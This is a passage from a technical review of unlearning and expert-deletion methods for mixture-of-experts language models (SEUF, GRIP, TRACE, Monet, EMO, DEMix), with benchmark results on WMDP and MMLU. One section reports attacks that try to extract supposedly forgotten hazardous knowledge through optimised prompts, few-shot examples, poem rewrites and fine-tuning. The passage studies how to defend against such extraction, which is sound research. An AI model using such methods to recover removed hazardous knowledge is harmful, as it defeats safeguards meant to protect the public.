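To find out whether the models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% for one group to zero in every layer and tested each model on the matching subject. Without the code neurons, no model solved more than 0.4% of the problems in either of two programming tests, although the best models had solved over 90% before. Without the mathematics neurons, accuracy on grade-school word problems fell to about 1% or less. Zeroing a random 10% of neurons never lowered the score on any task by more than 16 points.

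These results show that deleting the neurons removes the model's ability in the domain, but a removal claim also requires that little else is lost. The ablation tests cover only the subject whose neurons were deleted. Most of those neurons also rank highly for other groups, so the damage elsewhere is probably large. A model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero in programming.

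Some of the lost accuracy may also reflect question format rather than domain knowledge. In Qwen3.5, zeroing the neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy on a Chinese exam benchmark from 84% to 37%, while zeroing those for Chinese free text lowered it only to 77%. In Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy on one medical test rose from 15% to 46% after an ablation, because the model stopped answering "maybe" to almost every question.

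Deleting whole experts would be even cruder, and the routing figures allow a rough estimate of the effects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, deleting the experts enriched for one domain would remove 16% of all experts. They handle 40% of that domain's assignments, so the other 60% would still reach their usual experts. They also handle 14% of the assignments from other domains, close to the 16% expected from a random choice of experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the deletion would hardly be selective, since the target domain would lose 27% of its assignments and the others 23%.

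Methods for shrinking models provide some direct evidence about deleting experts, though they choose the most dispensable experts rather than those tied to a domain. Deleting a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash's experts with a method called REAP lowered the average score on eleven tasks from 74.7 to 69.0. When Zhou and colleagues instead used RAMP scores to delete the same fraction of neurons across all experts, the average fell only to 71.9. With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B deleted, however, REAP scored higher than neuron deletion.

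The mixture of domains within experts fits the severe general damage that Jin and colleagues saw when they zeroed the experts most associated with hazardous text. Deleting a domain cleanly probably requires training that pushes the router to keep domains apart, as in the EMO model.

### Expert selection shift

Instead of deleting experts, a developer can apply post-hoc unlearning to the weights inside them. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried four standard unlearning methods on two MoE models and two dense ones, and found that the methods do much worse on MoE models. On Qwen1.5-MoE, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on WMDP from 41.9% to 29.5%, but also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 59.8% to 33.9%.

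They attribute the damage to *expert selection shift*. Before unlearning, between 6 and 9 of the 64 experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received most of the tokens from the forget data. As gradient ascent went on, the model chose fewer and fewer of the same experts for that data. The process seems to run as follows:

1. Unlearning changes whichever weights most easily raise the loss on the forget data. The router is an easy target, because one small matrix controls access to every expert in the layer.
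2. The router begins to send forget queries to experts that know less about them. The model answers worse, so unlearning appears to be working.
3. The original experts no longer take part in these predictions. They receive no further updates from the forget data and keep much of what they stored.
4. The replacement experts receive the updates instead and lose abilities that have nothing to do with the forget data.

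A router with frozen weights can still change which experts it chooses during unlearning, because its choice also depends on the hidden state that reaches it, and that state changes when unlearning modifies experts in earlier layers. When Zhuang and colleagues updated only the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE, its MMLU score still fell to 32.4%.

### SEUF: unlearning a single expert

SEUF, short for Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework, tries to hold the forget data in place while unlearning acts on it. It can be combined with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU or similar methods, and has four steps:

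1. Run a sample of the forget data through the model; about 100,000 tokens are enough.
2. Compute an affinity score for every expert. This is the average of the routing weight $p^e(t)$, taken first over the tokens $t$ of each document $D$ and then over all documents:

$$s^e = \operatorname{mean}_{D}\left(\operatorname{mean}_{t\in D}\, p^e(t)\right).$$

3. Choose the one expert with the highest score in the whole model, and freeze everything except that expert and its router.
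4. Run the unlearning method with an added anchor loss, $\lVert \mathbf{g}-\mathbf{a}\rVert^2$, where $\mathbf{g}$ holds the router's output for each expert and $\mathbf{a}$ is 1 for the target expert and 0 for the others. This penalises the router for sending tokens elsewhere.

Adding SEUF to RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE raised MMLU accuracy after unlearning from 35.6% to 53.5%. WMDP accuracy was close to chance with or without SEUF, which changed only 0.06% of the model's weights.

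Targeting more experts made the results worse. Zhuang and colleagues compared several choices on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each time using gradient ascent until WMDP accuracy reached about 25%. The original model scored about 55% on MMLU.

| Experts unlearned | MMLU afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Top expert only | 51.0 |
| Top six in the same layer | 46.5 |
| Top expert plus four shared experts | 35.5 |
| Top three in different layers | 28.5 |
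| Top six in different layers | 25.7 |

Shared experts process every token, so damage to them affects all text. For the other cases, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that updates in several layers disrupt one another.

High affinity may matter less than the method implies. In one comparison, Zhuang and colleagues applied RMU to a randomly chosen expert. On Qwen1.5-MoE, this produced much less forgetting than SEUF, leaving WMDP accuracy at 35.1% instead of 25.4%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, it lowered WMDP accuracy to 27.2%, slightly below SEUF's 28.6%, but lost 2.4 more points on MMLU. On a second benchmark, RWKU, targeting the high-affinity expert produced more forgetting in both models. Choosing an expert by affinity therefore helps in most cases, but effective forgetting does not prove that the chosen expert held the knowledge.

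Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, dispute the choice of a single expert. They point out that forget data activates several experts in DeepSeek and Qwen models, and they trace the collateral damage to a mismatch in routing. For unlearning that combines gradient ascent on forget data with ordinary training on retain data, the gradient for expert $e$ is

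$$-\,p^f_e\,\bar g^f_e + \lambda\,p^r_e\,\bar g^r_e .$$

Here $p^f_e$ and $p^r_e$ are the fractions of forget and retain tokens that the router sends to expert $e$, $\bar g^f_e$ and $\bar g^r_e$ are the average gradients from those tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the overall weight of the retain data. An expert that receives many forget tokens and few retain tokens is pushed strongly to forget, with little protection for retained knowledge. Raising $\lambda$ strengthens the protection in every expert, including those that already have enough.

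The TRACE method selects all experts with unusually high forget traffic and gives extra weight to the retain tokens that pass through them. On WMDP, it preserved 9% more utility, in relative terms, than the strongest competing method at a similar level of forgetting. Updating several experts can therefore be worthwhile if the retain data reaches them.

### GRIP: constraining the router

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, replace SEUF's soft penalty on the router with a hard constraint, and allow unlearning to change all the experts. The constraint applies to the retain data. Let $x_i$ be the hidden state of a retained input, and let $\Delta\theta_j$ be a proposed change to the row of the router matrix that scores expert $j$. GRIP requires

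$$\Delta\theta_j\cdot x_i = 0 \quad\text{if the router chose expert } j \text{ for } x_i,$$
$$\Delta\theta_j\cdot x_i \le \tau_{ij} \quad\text{otherwise},$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the gap between the score of expert $j$ and the lowest score among the chosen experts. The chosen experts keep their scores and no other expert can overtake them, so the selection for $x_i$ stays the same. To enforce the first condition, GRIP subtracts from each router update the part that would change the scores of retained inputs that use the expert.

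Applying these conditions to all the retain data would take too much computation, so the program enforces them only on the current batch, which makes unlearning take 1.71 times as long. A faster version first runs unlearning without constraints and then adjusts each router once to reproduce the original scores on the retain data as closely as possible. This takes 1.21 times as long.

Zhu and colleagues measure the effect by *routing stability*, the overlap between the experts chosen before and after unlearning, averaged over retained inputs:

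$$\mathrm{RS} = \operatorname{mean}_x\frac{|S_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)\cap S_{\mathrm{post}}(x)|}{|S_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)\cup S_{\mathrm{post}}(x)|}.$$

A routing stability of 1 means that no expert selection changed. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts per token, so the lowest value measured without constraints, 0.21, means that about five of the eight were different. GRIP kept routing stability at 0.94 or higher across the four unlearning methods tested on this model.

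This measure covers only the retain data, so it does not directly detect the shift that hides knowledge. GRIP lets forget queries change experts, though Zhu and colleagues argue that the constraint limits such changes indirectly, because the same router rows score both retain and forget text. Constraining only the routing of forget data worked poorly, leaving MMLU at 41%.

*Expert forcing* tests for hidden knowledge. It overrides the router for forget queries whose experts changed during unlearning and sends each query through its original experts. If accuracy rises, the bypassed experts still held usable knowledge. The table gives results for RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose original MMLU score was about 70%.

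| Router | Experts updated | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Routing stability | Gain from forcing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | All | 26 | 35 | 0.43 | 11 |
| Soft penalty (SEUF) | One | 25 | 58 | 0.89 | 8 |
| Soft penalty | All | 26 | 47 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Hard constraint | One | 27 | 60 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Hard constraint (GRIP) | All | 24 | 65 | 0.96 | 3 |

These results suggest that the advantage of unlearning only one expert depends on unstable routing. Updating all the experts lowered MMLU by 11 points under the soft penalty but raised it by 5 points under the hard constraint, where the update also left less knowledge for forcing to recover.

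GRIP aims to preserve the original routing, which is a questionable standard of success. The ideal is a model trained without the forget data, and that model would probably have learned a somewhat different router. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that preserving the original routing may lead away from the ideal when the forget data is large or closely tied to the retain data.

### Whether the knowledge leaves the model

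SEUF and GRIP both overwrite weights in place without deleting any experts, so the finished model has the same structure and size as before. The new weights may still contain some of the old knowledge.

SEUF probably leaves a good deal of the knowledge in the model. It changes only one of the 1,440 experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 24 layers of 60 experts each. That expert is unlikely to have stored most of the model's knowledge of cybersecurity, since Zhou and colleagues found domain neurons more widely spread in this model than in the other five they measured. A likelier explanation for SEUF's effect is that the anchor loss keeps hazardous text routed to the damaged expert, whose output then disrupts later layers. Knowledge in other experts and in the shared parameters could survive intact.

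GRIP changes more experts, and the small gain from forcing is encouraging. But forcing is a limited test because it restores the original choice of experts without restoring the hidden states they used to receive. RMU scrambles hidden states on forget data, so an expert could still contain the knowledge without it affecting the output, even when the router is overridden.

Both methods also resist hostile prompts fairly well. Zhuang and colleagues optimised 400 prompts to draw forgotten facts from a model unlearned with SEUF, and accuracy stayed at about 1%. Zhu and colleagues added five worked examples to the WMDP questions or rewrote the questions as poems. Accuracy rose to 28–29% with GRIP, 33–34% with SEUF and 37–38% with unconstrained unlearning.

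None of these attacks changes the weights, so they cannot replace a relearning test. The closest evidence is from Jin and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning undid most of the effect of RMU on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also an MoE. SEUF or GRIP might slow such a recovery, but SEUF leaves 99.94% of the weights unchanged, and fine-tuning can draw on these. A later method, REX, is meant to avoid this weakness by moving the knowledge into experts that can then be deleted.

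## Learned routers trained to keep domains apart: Monet and EMO

SEUF and GRIP have to work with whatever specialisation the experts developed in ordinary training. Developers can instead keep a learned router and change the model or its training so that the router separates domains better. Monet uses a very large number of very small experts, while EMO makes all the tokens in a document share a limited set of experts.

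### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

With only a few dozen experts in a layer, each has to cover many unrelated topics. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, try to avoid this with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory, so Monet assembles each expert from two parts. In the simpler of its two versions, expert $(i,j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x),$$

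where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. There are 512 matrices $U_i$ and 512 matrices $V_j$, which give $512^2 = 262{,}144$ combinations. The router scores the two sets separately and multiplies the scores. The other version, which performs better, builds each expert from a left and a right half. Two extra loss terms spread the use of the parts evenly and reward the router for strongly preferring one expert for each token. Neither term refers to domains.

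Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet with 1.4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for a dense model of similar size trained on the same data. They then divided the MMLU questions into 14 domains and assigned an expert to a domain if the expert's routing probability in that domain was at least twice as high as in any other. Each domain received 2.2% of the experts on average, and about two-thirds of experts were not assigned to any domain.

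Next, they masked the experts of one domain at a time, so that the model could no longer use them, and retested all 14 domains. They did the same with OLMoE and the dense model. No expert in OLMoE met the twofold rule, so they removed the expert that each domain activated most. The table gives the average accuracy loss over the 14 maskings.

| Model | Loss in the masked domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) |
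|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dense model | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Monet's accuracy losses are much more selective, but also small. Masking the biology experts lowered biology accuracy from 40.5% to 35.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model kept more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Chemistry fell to chance level, but from only 29.6%, and mathematics was already at chance before masking. The engineering test has just 145 questions, so its drop of 4.1 points amounts to six answers.

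The results were clearer for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained another Monet on code and measured the share of problems it could solve within 100 attempts. Masking the Python experts lowered the share for Python from 31.6% to 1.1%, and masking the PHP experts lowered the share for PHP from 28.2% to 1.6%. Scores in the other languages fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. Masking the JavaScript experts lowered the JavaScript score only from 30.4% to 21.3%, although three times as many experts were masked as for Python.

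The failed answers suggest that some of this loss is a loss of syntax rather than programming knowledge. When asked to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string, the masked model wrote a C-style main function. It might still have been able to read Python or explain what a Python program does, but the test did not measure this.

Masking more experts might remove more of a domain. In an experiment on toxic text, Park and colleagues ranked experts by how closely their use correlated with toxicity. When they masked 4.1% of the experts, 77% of a set of provocative prompts still produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts. Masking 14.4% reduced this to 56% and lowered the average benchmark score by about one point.

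But masking an expert in Monet does not delete its weights. Every expert has two parts and shares one of them with each of 1,022 other experts. Masking expert $(i,j)$ blocks one combination but leaves both parts in the model, so anyone with the weights can remove the mask and restore the expert exactly. To delete $U_i$, developers would have to give up all 512 experts that use it. Further training might also bring the knowledge back through other combinations of the same parts. Park and colleagues tested the masked models without training them further, so their results cannot rule this out.

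### EMO: a pool of experts for each document

Small experts give a router the means to separate domains but little reason to do so. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, add a reason. They observe that a document usually stays within one domain, and require all its tokens to use the same pool of experts. During training, each layer with experts works as follows:

1. For each token $t$, the router computes a probability distribution $p_t$ over the experts.
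2. The layer averages these distributions over the document's $T$ tokens. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the document's pool:

$$\mathcal{D} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t,\; d\right).$$

3. The layer sets the probabilities of all experts outside $\mathcal{D}$ to zero, rescales the rest, and chooses each token's experts from the pool.

Nobody has to label the text or decide in advance where biology ends and medicine begins. The router can learn to give similar pools to documents with similar content.

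The pool size $d$ controls how strict the rule is. If $d$ equals the number of experts each token uses, all tokens in a document must use the same ones. If it equals the total number of experts, the model is an ordinary MoE. In a preliminary experiment with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU when it kept 32 experts per layer but only 33.6% with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a new pool size for each document, from 8 to the maximum, which raised the score with all experts to 38.1%. With sizes drawn this way, the average document may use more than half of the experts.

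### Balancing the load across documents

The pool rule conflicts with the usual way of spreading work over experts. The standard extra loss is proportional to

$$\sum_i f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is that expert's average routing probability. This sum is lowest when all experts receive equal use. Training programs often compute it separately on each device, over a small batch of perhaps a few documents. Two documents with pools of 32 can use at most 64 experts between them. The loss then pushes the router to spread each document over more experts, which is the opposite of what the pool rule requires.

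Wang and colleagues instead compute $f_i$ over the documents on all devices. A medical article and a film review can then use different experts and still balance each other. This change removed many of the gradient spikes that had made training unstable.

Balancing expert use evenly over the whole corpus makes it harder to remove a narrow domain. EMO's router chooses from 127 experts per layer, so under equal use each expert handles about 0.8% of the assignments. A subject that makes up 0.01% of the training text is too small to fill one expert's share, so the balancing loss favours experts that combine it with other subjects. Many hazardous subjects are probably this rare.

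### What the expert groups correspond to

EMO has 14 billion weights and uses 1 billion of them for each token. Every layer has one shared expert. Wang and colleagues trained EMO on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate. They trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data. With all experts in use, EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU and the standard model scored 42.4%. EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard model on the other four sets of tests.

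To see what the routers had learned, Wang and colleagues sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. An AI coding tool described each cluster. EMO's clusters included health and wellness, US politics, and film and music reviews, while the standard model's included prepositions and definite articles. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's announcement, gives the example of a health article. In EMO, almost all the article's tokens fall into the health cluster, while in the standard model the largest group of them falls into a cluster of possessives and definite articles.

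The pool rule pushes the tokens of one document toward the same experts, so it is more informative that different documents on one subject also share experts. Wang and colleagues checked this with 20 million web documents in 24 domains labelled by people. For each domain, they averaged the router's output into one vector, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns of expert use. Most pairs of domains scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The separation was strongest in the later layers. In the early layers of both models, the domains' vectors were much more alike, so deleting experts there would probably be less selective.

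### Keeping a small subset

The main experiment tests whether a few experts can handle a domain alone. For each of 16 subject groups in MMLU, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts in every layer by their average routing probability on sample questions, kept the highest-ranked ones, and discarded the rest. A single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to choose a good subset.

The table shows EMO's accuracy without further training. It also includes a second model, which was trained as a standard MoE for the first trillion tokens and with the pool rule only for the last 50 billion. GSM8K is a test of grade-school math word problems.

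| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU (%) | Pool rule added late, MMLU (%) | EMO, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 6.9 |

The standard MoE lost about 10 points when cut to 32 experts in the same way, and about 15 when cut to 16. Easy-EP, a more elaborate selection method, helped it at larger sizes but did not prevent the collapse. The difference between the models therefore comes mainly from training. Results from the late-rule model suggest that developers could add some of this separation to an existing MoE without repeating the whole training run.

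The averages above leave out the MMLU category "other", a mixture of questions that fit nowhere else. In models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's subsets of 32 and 8 experts did worse in this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, although they had matched or beaten such models in the specific subjects. A subset is therefore more specialised than a general-purpose model of the same size, and discarding the other experts does remove some knowledge.

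### From keeping experts to deleting them

EMO's results are strong evidence that a subset of experts can be sufficient for a domain. With 32 of the 128 experts in each layer, plus the shared expert, attention and other shared parameters, the model handles biology almost as well as it does with all its experts. Showing that the knowledge can be removed would require deleting those 32 experts and testing what the model can do with the other 96. Wang and colleagues did not run that experiment. They suggest switching off groups of experts as an alternative to filtering the training data, for example to keep gambling and adult content out of products for children or to restrict biomedical knowledge, but they do not measure how much of a domain would remain.

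The scores in the table are not enough to answer this. Going from 32 experts to 128 adds only 1.4 points on MMLU, but this is the gain from adding the other 96 when the best 32 are already present. It does not show that the other 96 hold little knowledge of the subject. If either group alone is enough to answer a question, the model can still answer it after the best 32 are deleted, even though adding the other 96 to them gained nothing.

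EMO's training gives reasons to expect such duplication. When a document gets a small pool of experts, those experts must learn to predict it without the rest, but the loss doesn't penalise other experts for learning the same material. When a similar document gets a large pool, its tokens can reach and update many more experts. The shared expert and attention learn from every document, whatever the pool size.

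Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-expert subset and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the subset alone, probably because the router still sent some tokens to the other 96 experts.

Research on standard MoE models also shows that experts the router strongly prefers can be dispensable. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a test on OLMoE that removes the active experts with the highest routing weights, one layer at a time. Removing seven of the eight active experts raised perplexity by less than 9% on average in the tested layers up to layer 9, but by about 54% in layer 15. Deleting experts in all layers at once would do more damage, but high use in one layer does not show that the model depends on those experts.

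Deleting a subset of 32 experts would probably damage other domains as well. A layer has only 127 experts to choose from, so with 16 subsets of 32, each expert belongs to about four subsets on average. Even with as little overlap as possible, two subsets would share about a fifth of their experts. Subsets of 8 could in principle be almost separate, but they lose 6.7 points on MMLU, so they do not contain everything the full model uses for a subject.

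### An experiment that would settle the question

Ai2 has released EMO, the matching standard MoE, and the training code, so other researchers can test deletion directly. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) is a good example to follow for the first steps. That study chose groups of experts in a standard MoE by their routing and fixed its predictions before deleting any experts. It counted an effect only if it was larger than the effect of deleting the same number of random experts. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under this test. How heavily the router used a group did not predict how much damage deleting it caused or whether that damage stayed within one domain.

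For EMO, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose a domain, such as biology, and rank experts by how much more the router uses them for biology than for other text, which leaves out general-purpose experts.
2. Delete the top 8, 16 and 32 experts per layer, and let the router choose among the rest. Test biology, neighbouring subjects such as medicine, and unrelated ones.
3. Delete equally many random experts in EMO, and repeat the targeted deletion in the standard MoE.
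4. Train another EMO without the biology text. Wang and colleagues already trained models on 130 billion tokens, so this comparison is feasible at that scale.
5. Run relearning tests on the reduced model and the filtered one, first with a small sample of biology text and then with unrelated text.

If biology performance fell to the level of the filtered model, performance on other subjects stayed about the same, and the reduced model relearned biology no faster than the filtered model, the deleted experts would have held nearly all the removable knowledge. If biology performance barely fell, the other experts or the shared parameters must hold enough biology knowledge to compensate. If it fell sharply but recovered quickly with retraining, the deletion would mostly have cut off access to knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

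## One expert for each labelled domain: DEMix layers

EMO's router has to learn which documents belong together. A developer who already knows where each document came from can skip the router and give each source its own expert. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) did this five years before EMO. It also compared deleting an expert with never training on its domain, a comparison still missing for EMO.

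### How the label picks the expert

DEMix, short for "domain expert mixture", replaces every feed-forward layer of a transformer with a set of experts, one per domain. For a training text with domain label $d$, the weight of expert $j$ is

$$g_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j=d,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every token of a text from domain $d$ passes through expert $d$ in every layer, and the text updates no other expert. Training needs no balancing loss, because each domain supplies the same amount of data. Attention and the embeddings are shared, so text from all domains updates them.

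Each document's label is the dataset it came from. Gururangan and colleagues used eight datasets: Reddit comments (25 billion words), news articles (15 billion), US court opinions (10.5 billion), medical papers (9.5 billion), web pages (6.5 billion), computer science papers (4.5 billion), Amazon reviews (2.1 billion) and newswire sentences (0.7 billion). When they alternated expert layers with ordinary shared ones, as earlier MoE models did, the results were worse, especially in the domains whose vocabulary overlapped least with the others.

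The four DEMix models use 125 million, 350 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion weights to process each text, as dense models of those sizes would. With all eight experts per layer, they have 512 million, 1.8 billion, 3.8 billion and 7.0 billion weights in total. These figures imply that each domain's experts in the smallest model hold about 55 million weights. The other 70 million weights used for each text are shared across domains, so the same weights process medical papers and Reddit comments. In the largest model, the shared weights make up a little over a third of those used for each text.

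### Perplexity against dense models

The table shows average perplexity over the eight domains. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. All models of the same size had the same computing budget, about 48 hours of training.

| Model | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20.6 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| Dense, equal data per domain | 19.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
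| Dense, equal data, label as first token | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| DEMix, label picks the expert | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| DEMix, several experts mixed | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

Separate experts helped the smallest model most. At the largest size, DEMix with one expert per text only matched the dense model, despite having five times as many weights in total. A dense model given the domain label as an extra token did as well as DEMix with mixed experts, so the label was useful at that size but separate experts added no further benefit.

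The averages combine gains and losses. In the largest model, DEMix lowered perplexity from 13.5 to 12.2 on computer science papers and from 14.0 to 12.6 on reviews. It raised perplexity from 13.8 to 14.6 on web pages, from 12.5 to 13.3 on news and from 28.4 to 30.6 on Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the losses to overlap, since web pages, news and Reddit cover many subjects and a model predicts them better if it can learn from the other domains too.

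The published version, *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), adds a comparison with GShard, a mixture-of-experts model with a learned router. GShard did worse with a similar amount of compute, and its experts did not separate by domain.

### Estimating the domain of unlabelled text

Text that arrives after training often has no label, or fits several domains. DEMix then runs the text through all the experts and mixes their predictions:

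$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_j g_j\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, D=j),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $D$ is its unknown domain. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$g_j = \frac{p(x_{<t}\mid D=j)\,p(D=j)}{\sum_{k} p(x_{<t}\mid D=k)\,p(D=k)}.$$

An expert gets a high weight if it has predicted the text well so far and its domain had a high prior probability. This weighting requires no new parameters and no further training.

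Suppose that the experts for medicine, news and Reddit predict the first ten tokens of a text with perplexities of 10, 12 and 20. They then give those ten tokens probabilities of $10^{-10}$, $12^{-10}$ and $20^{-10}$, a ratio of about 1 : 0.16 : 0.001. If all three domains were equally likely in advance, the weights are 0.86 for medicine, 0.14 for news and almost nothing for Reddit. If the medical expert gives the word "virus" a probability of 0.30 and the news expert gives it 0.10, the mixture gives it about 0.27. With a prior of 0.8 for news and 0.1 for each of the others, the weights would be 0.44 for medicine and 0.56 for news.

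Gururangan and colleagues tried three priors: equal probabilities, a moving average of the weights from earlier text, and a fixed estimate from about 100,000 tokens of similar text. The fixed estimate worked best. With it, the smallest mixture reached a perplexity of 21.4 on eight new kinds of text, including tweets, contracts and COVID-19 papers, compared with 28.8 for the best single expert for each kind of text and 25.3 for a dense model trained on equal data per domain. At the largest size, the mixture was only slightly better than that dense model, at 17.0 compared with 17.1.

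The weights also show that source labels fit the text only loosely. For Reddit comments, the model gave about 80% of the weight to the Reddit expert, 11% to the web page expert and 8% to the news expert. For COVID-19 papers, it drew on the medical, news and newswire experts. The remaining experts can therefore partly replace one that is deleted.

### Removing an expert

To test removal, Gururangan and colleagues switched off one domain's experts in the smallest model and mixed those of the other seven domains. They compared the resulting perplexity on the removed domain with that of the intact model and that of a DEMix model trained from scratch without the domain. The last column gives the rise in perplexity after removal, divided by the rise for the model that never trained on the domain.

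| Domain | With its expert | Expert removed | Never trained on it | Share of the rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 71 |
| Computer science | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 69 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142 |
| News | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128 |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79 |
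| Reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 82 |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83 |

Deleting the experts has most of the effect of leaving the data out of training, and should do little harm to other domains. Text known to come from another domain never passes through the deleted experts, so the model's predictions for it stay exactly the same, which none of the post-hoc methods described earlier can guarantee. Predictions for other domains can get worse only if the model was mixing in the deleted experts to make them.

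In six domains, however, the model without the domain's expert still predicts that domain's text better than a model that never trained on it. On medical papers, its perplexity is 18.6, against 21.9 for the other model. The advantage most likely comes from the attention layers and embeddings, which trained on those papers, unlike the remaining experts. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain, because all domains share these parameters. Jin and colleagues describe the same limit in REX, which adds a separate cleanup after deleting its experts.

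The average of 83% does not measure the share of knowledge removed. For web pages and news, deleting the expert did more damage than leaving out the data, which suggests that deletion also disrupts the model. The shared parameters had learned to work with the missing experts. This disruption raises perplexity, while knowledge left in the shared parameters lowers it. The two effects can cancel, so a model with an expert deleted could match the perplexity of one never trained on the domain and still know more about it.

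Gururangan and colleagues replaced the comparison model's missing domain with out-of-copyright books, because its training program needed eight domains. The expert trained on books may help with news and web pages, which would also push those two shares above 100%.

Perplexity does not measure what kind of knowledge remains after an expert is removed, because learning medical vocabulary or the usual layout of a paper lowers it just as learning facts about viruses does. Source labels also don't cover everything written about a subject. A Reddit comment or news article about a virus trains the Reddit or news expert, so deleting the medical expert leaves that knowledge in place.

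Gururangan and colleagues do not report a relearning test. To run one, researchers could add a new expert module for medicine to both the reduced model and the model never trained on medicine, then compare how fast each learns from the same small sample of medical papers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues ran a similar fine-tuning test on GRAM, which builds on DEMix's domain modules (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

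### Experts added after training

DEMix can remove a domain more cleanly if it was added after the initial training. To add a domain, the developers copy the existing expert that fits it best, train only the copy on the new text, and freeze everything else. The new text cannot affect the shared parameters, so deleting the new expert restores the earlier model exactly. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) notes that FlexOlmo also freezes all shared parameters while training its experts.

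The new experts learned despite the freezing. Gururangan and colleagues added eight, training each for at most an hour on eight processors. Average perplexity on the new domains fell from 21.4 to 16.0 in the smallest model and from 17.0 to 12.5 in the largest, while perplexity on the original domains stayed the same or fell slightly.

Copying complicates later deletions, though. The expert for COVID-19 papers started as a copy of the medical expert, so if the developers deleted the medical expert, much of what it had learned could survive in the copy. They would have to delete both, or start new experts from random weights.

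### What hard separation costs in a small model

The first DEMix models gave every domain a full-sized expert. Wang and Lei (2026), in *SpecDrop*, instead kept the total number of weights fixed at about 30 million. They trained each model for ten passes over 500 million tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection with seven sources, including the web crawls CommonCrawl and C4, GitHub code, Wikipedia and arXiv papers. They averaged the results over three runs.

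SpecDrop, their own method, replaces the hard choice of expert with a soft one. All seven experts process every text, and the label only changes their weights:

$$\text{output} = \frac{p_a h_d + p_i\sum_{j\ne d}h_j}{p_a+(K-1)p_i} + h_{\text{shared}}.$$

Here $h_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $K$ is the number of experts, and $h_{\text{shared}}$ comes from an extra expert that processes all text equally. With $p_a=0.6$ and $p_i=0.4$, the expert for the text's domain gets 20% of the weight and each of the other six gets 13.3%. Setting $p_i$ to zero and leaving out the shared expert gives DEMix.

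| Model | Experts used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | None, one ordinary layer | 44.80 |
| No routing, with shared expert | All seven equally, plus shared | 45.28 |
| SpecDrop | All seven, own domain favoured, plus shared | 45.38 |
| No routing | All seven equally | 46.80 |
| Switch | One of 32 per token, learned router | 49.54 |
| Hash Layers | One of 8 per token, fixed random table | 52.05 |
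| DEMix | One of seven per text, by label | 53.31 |

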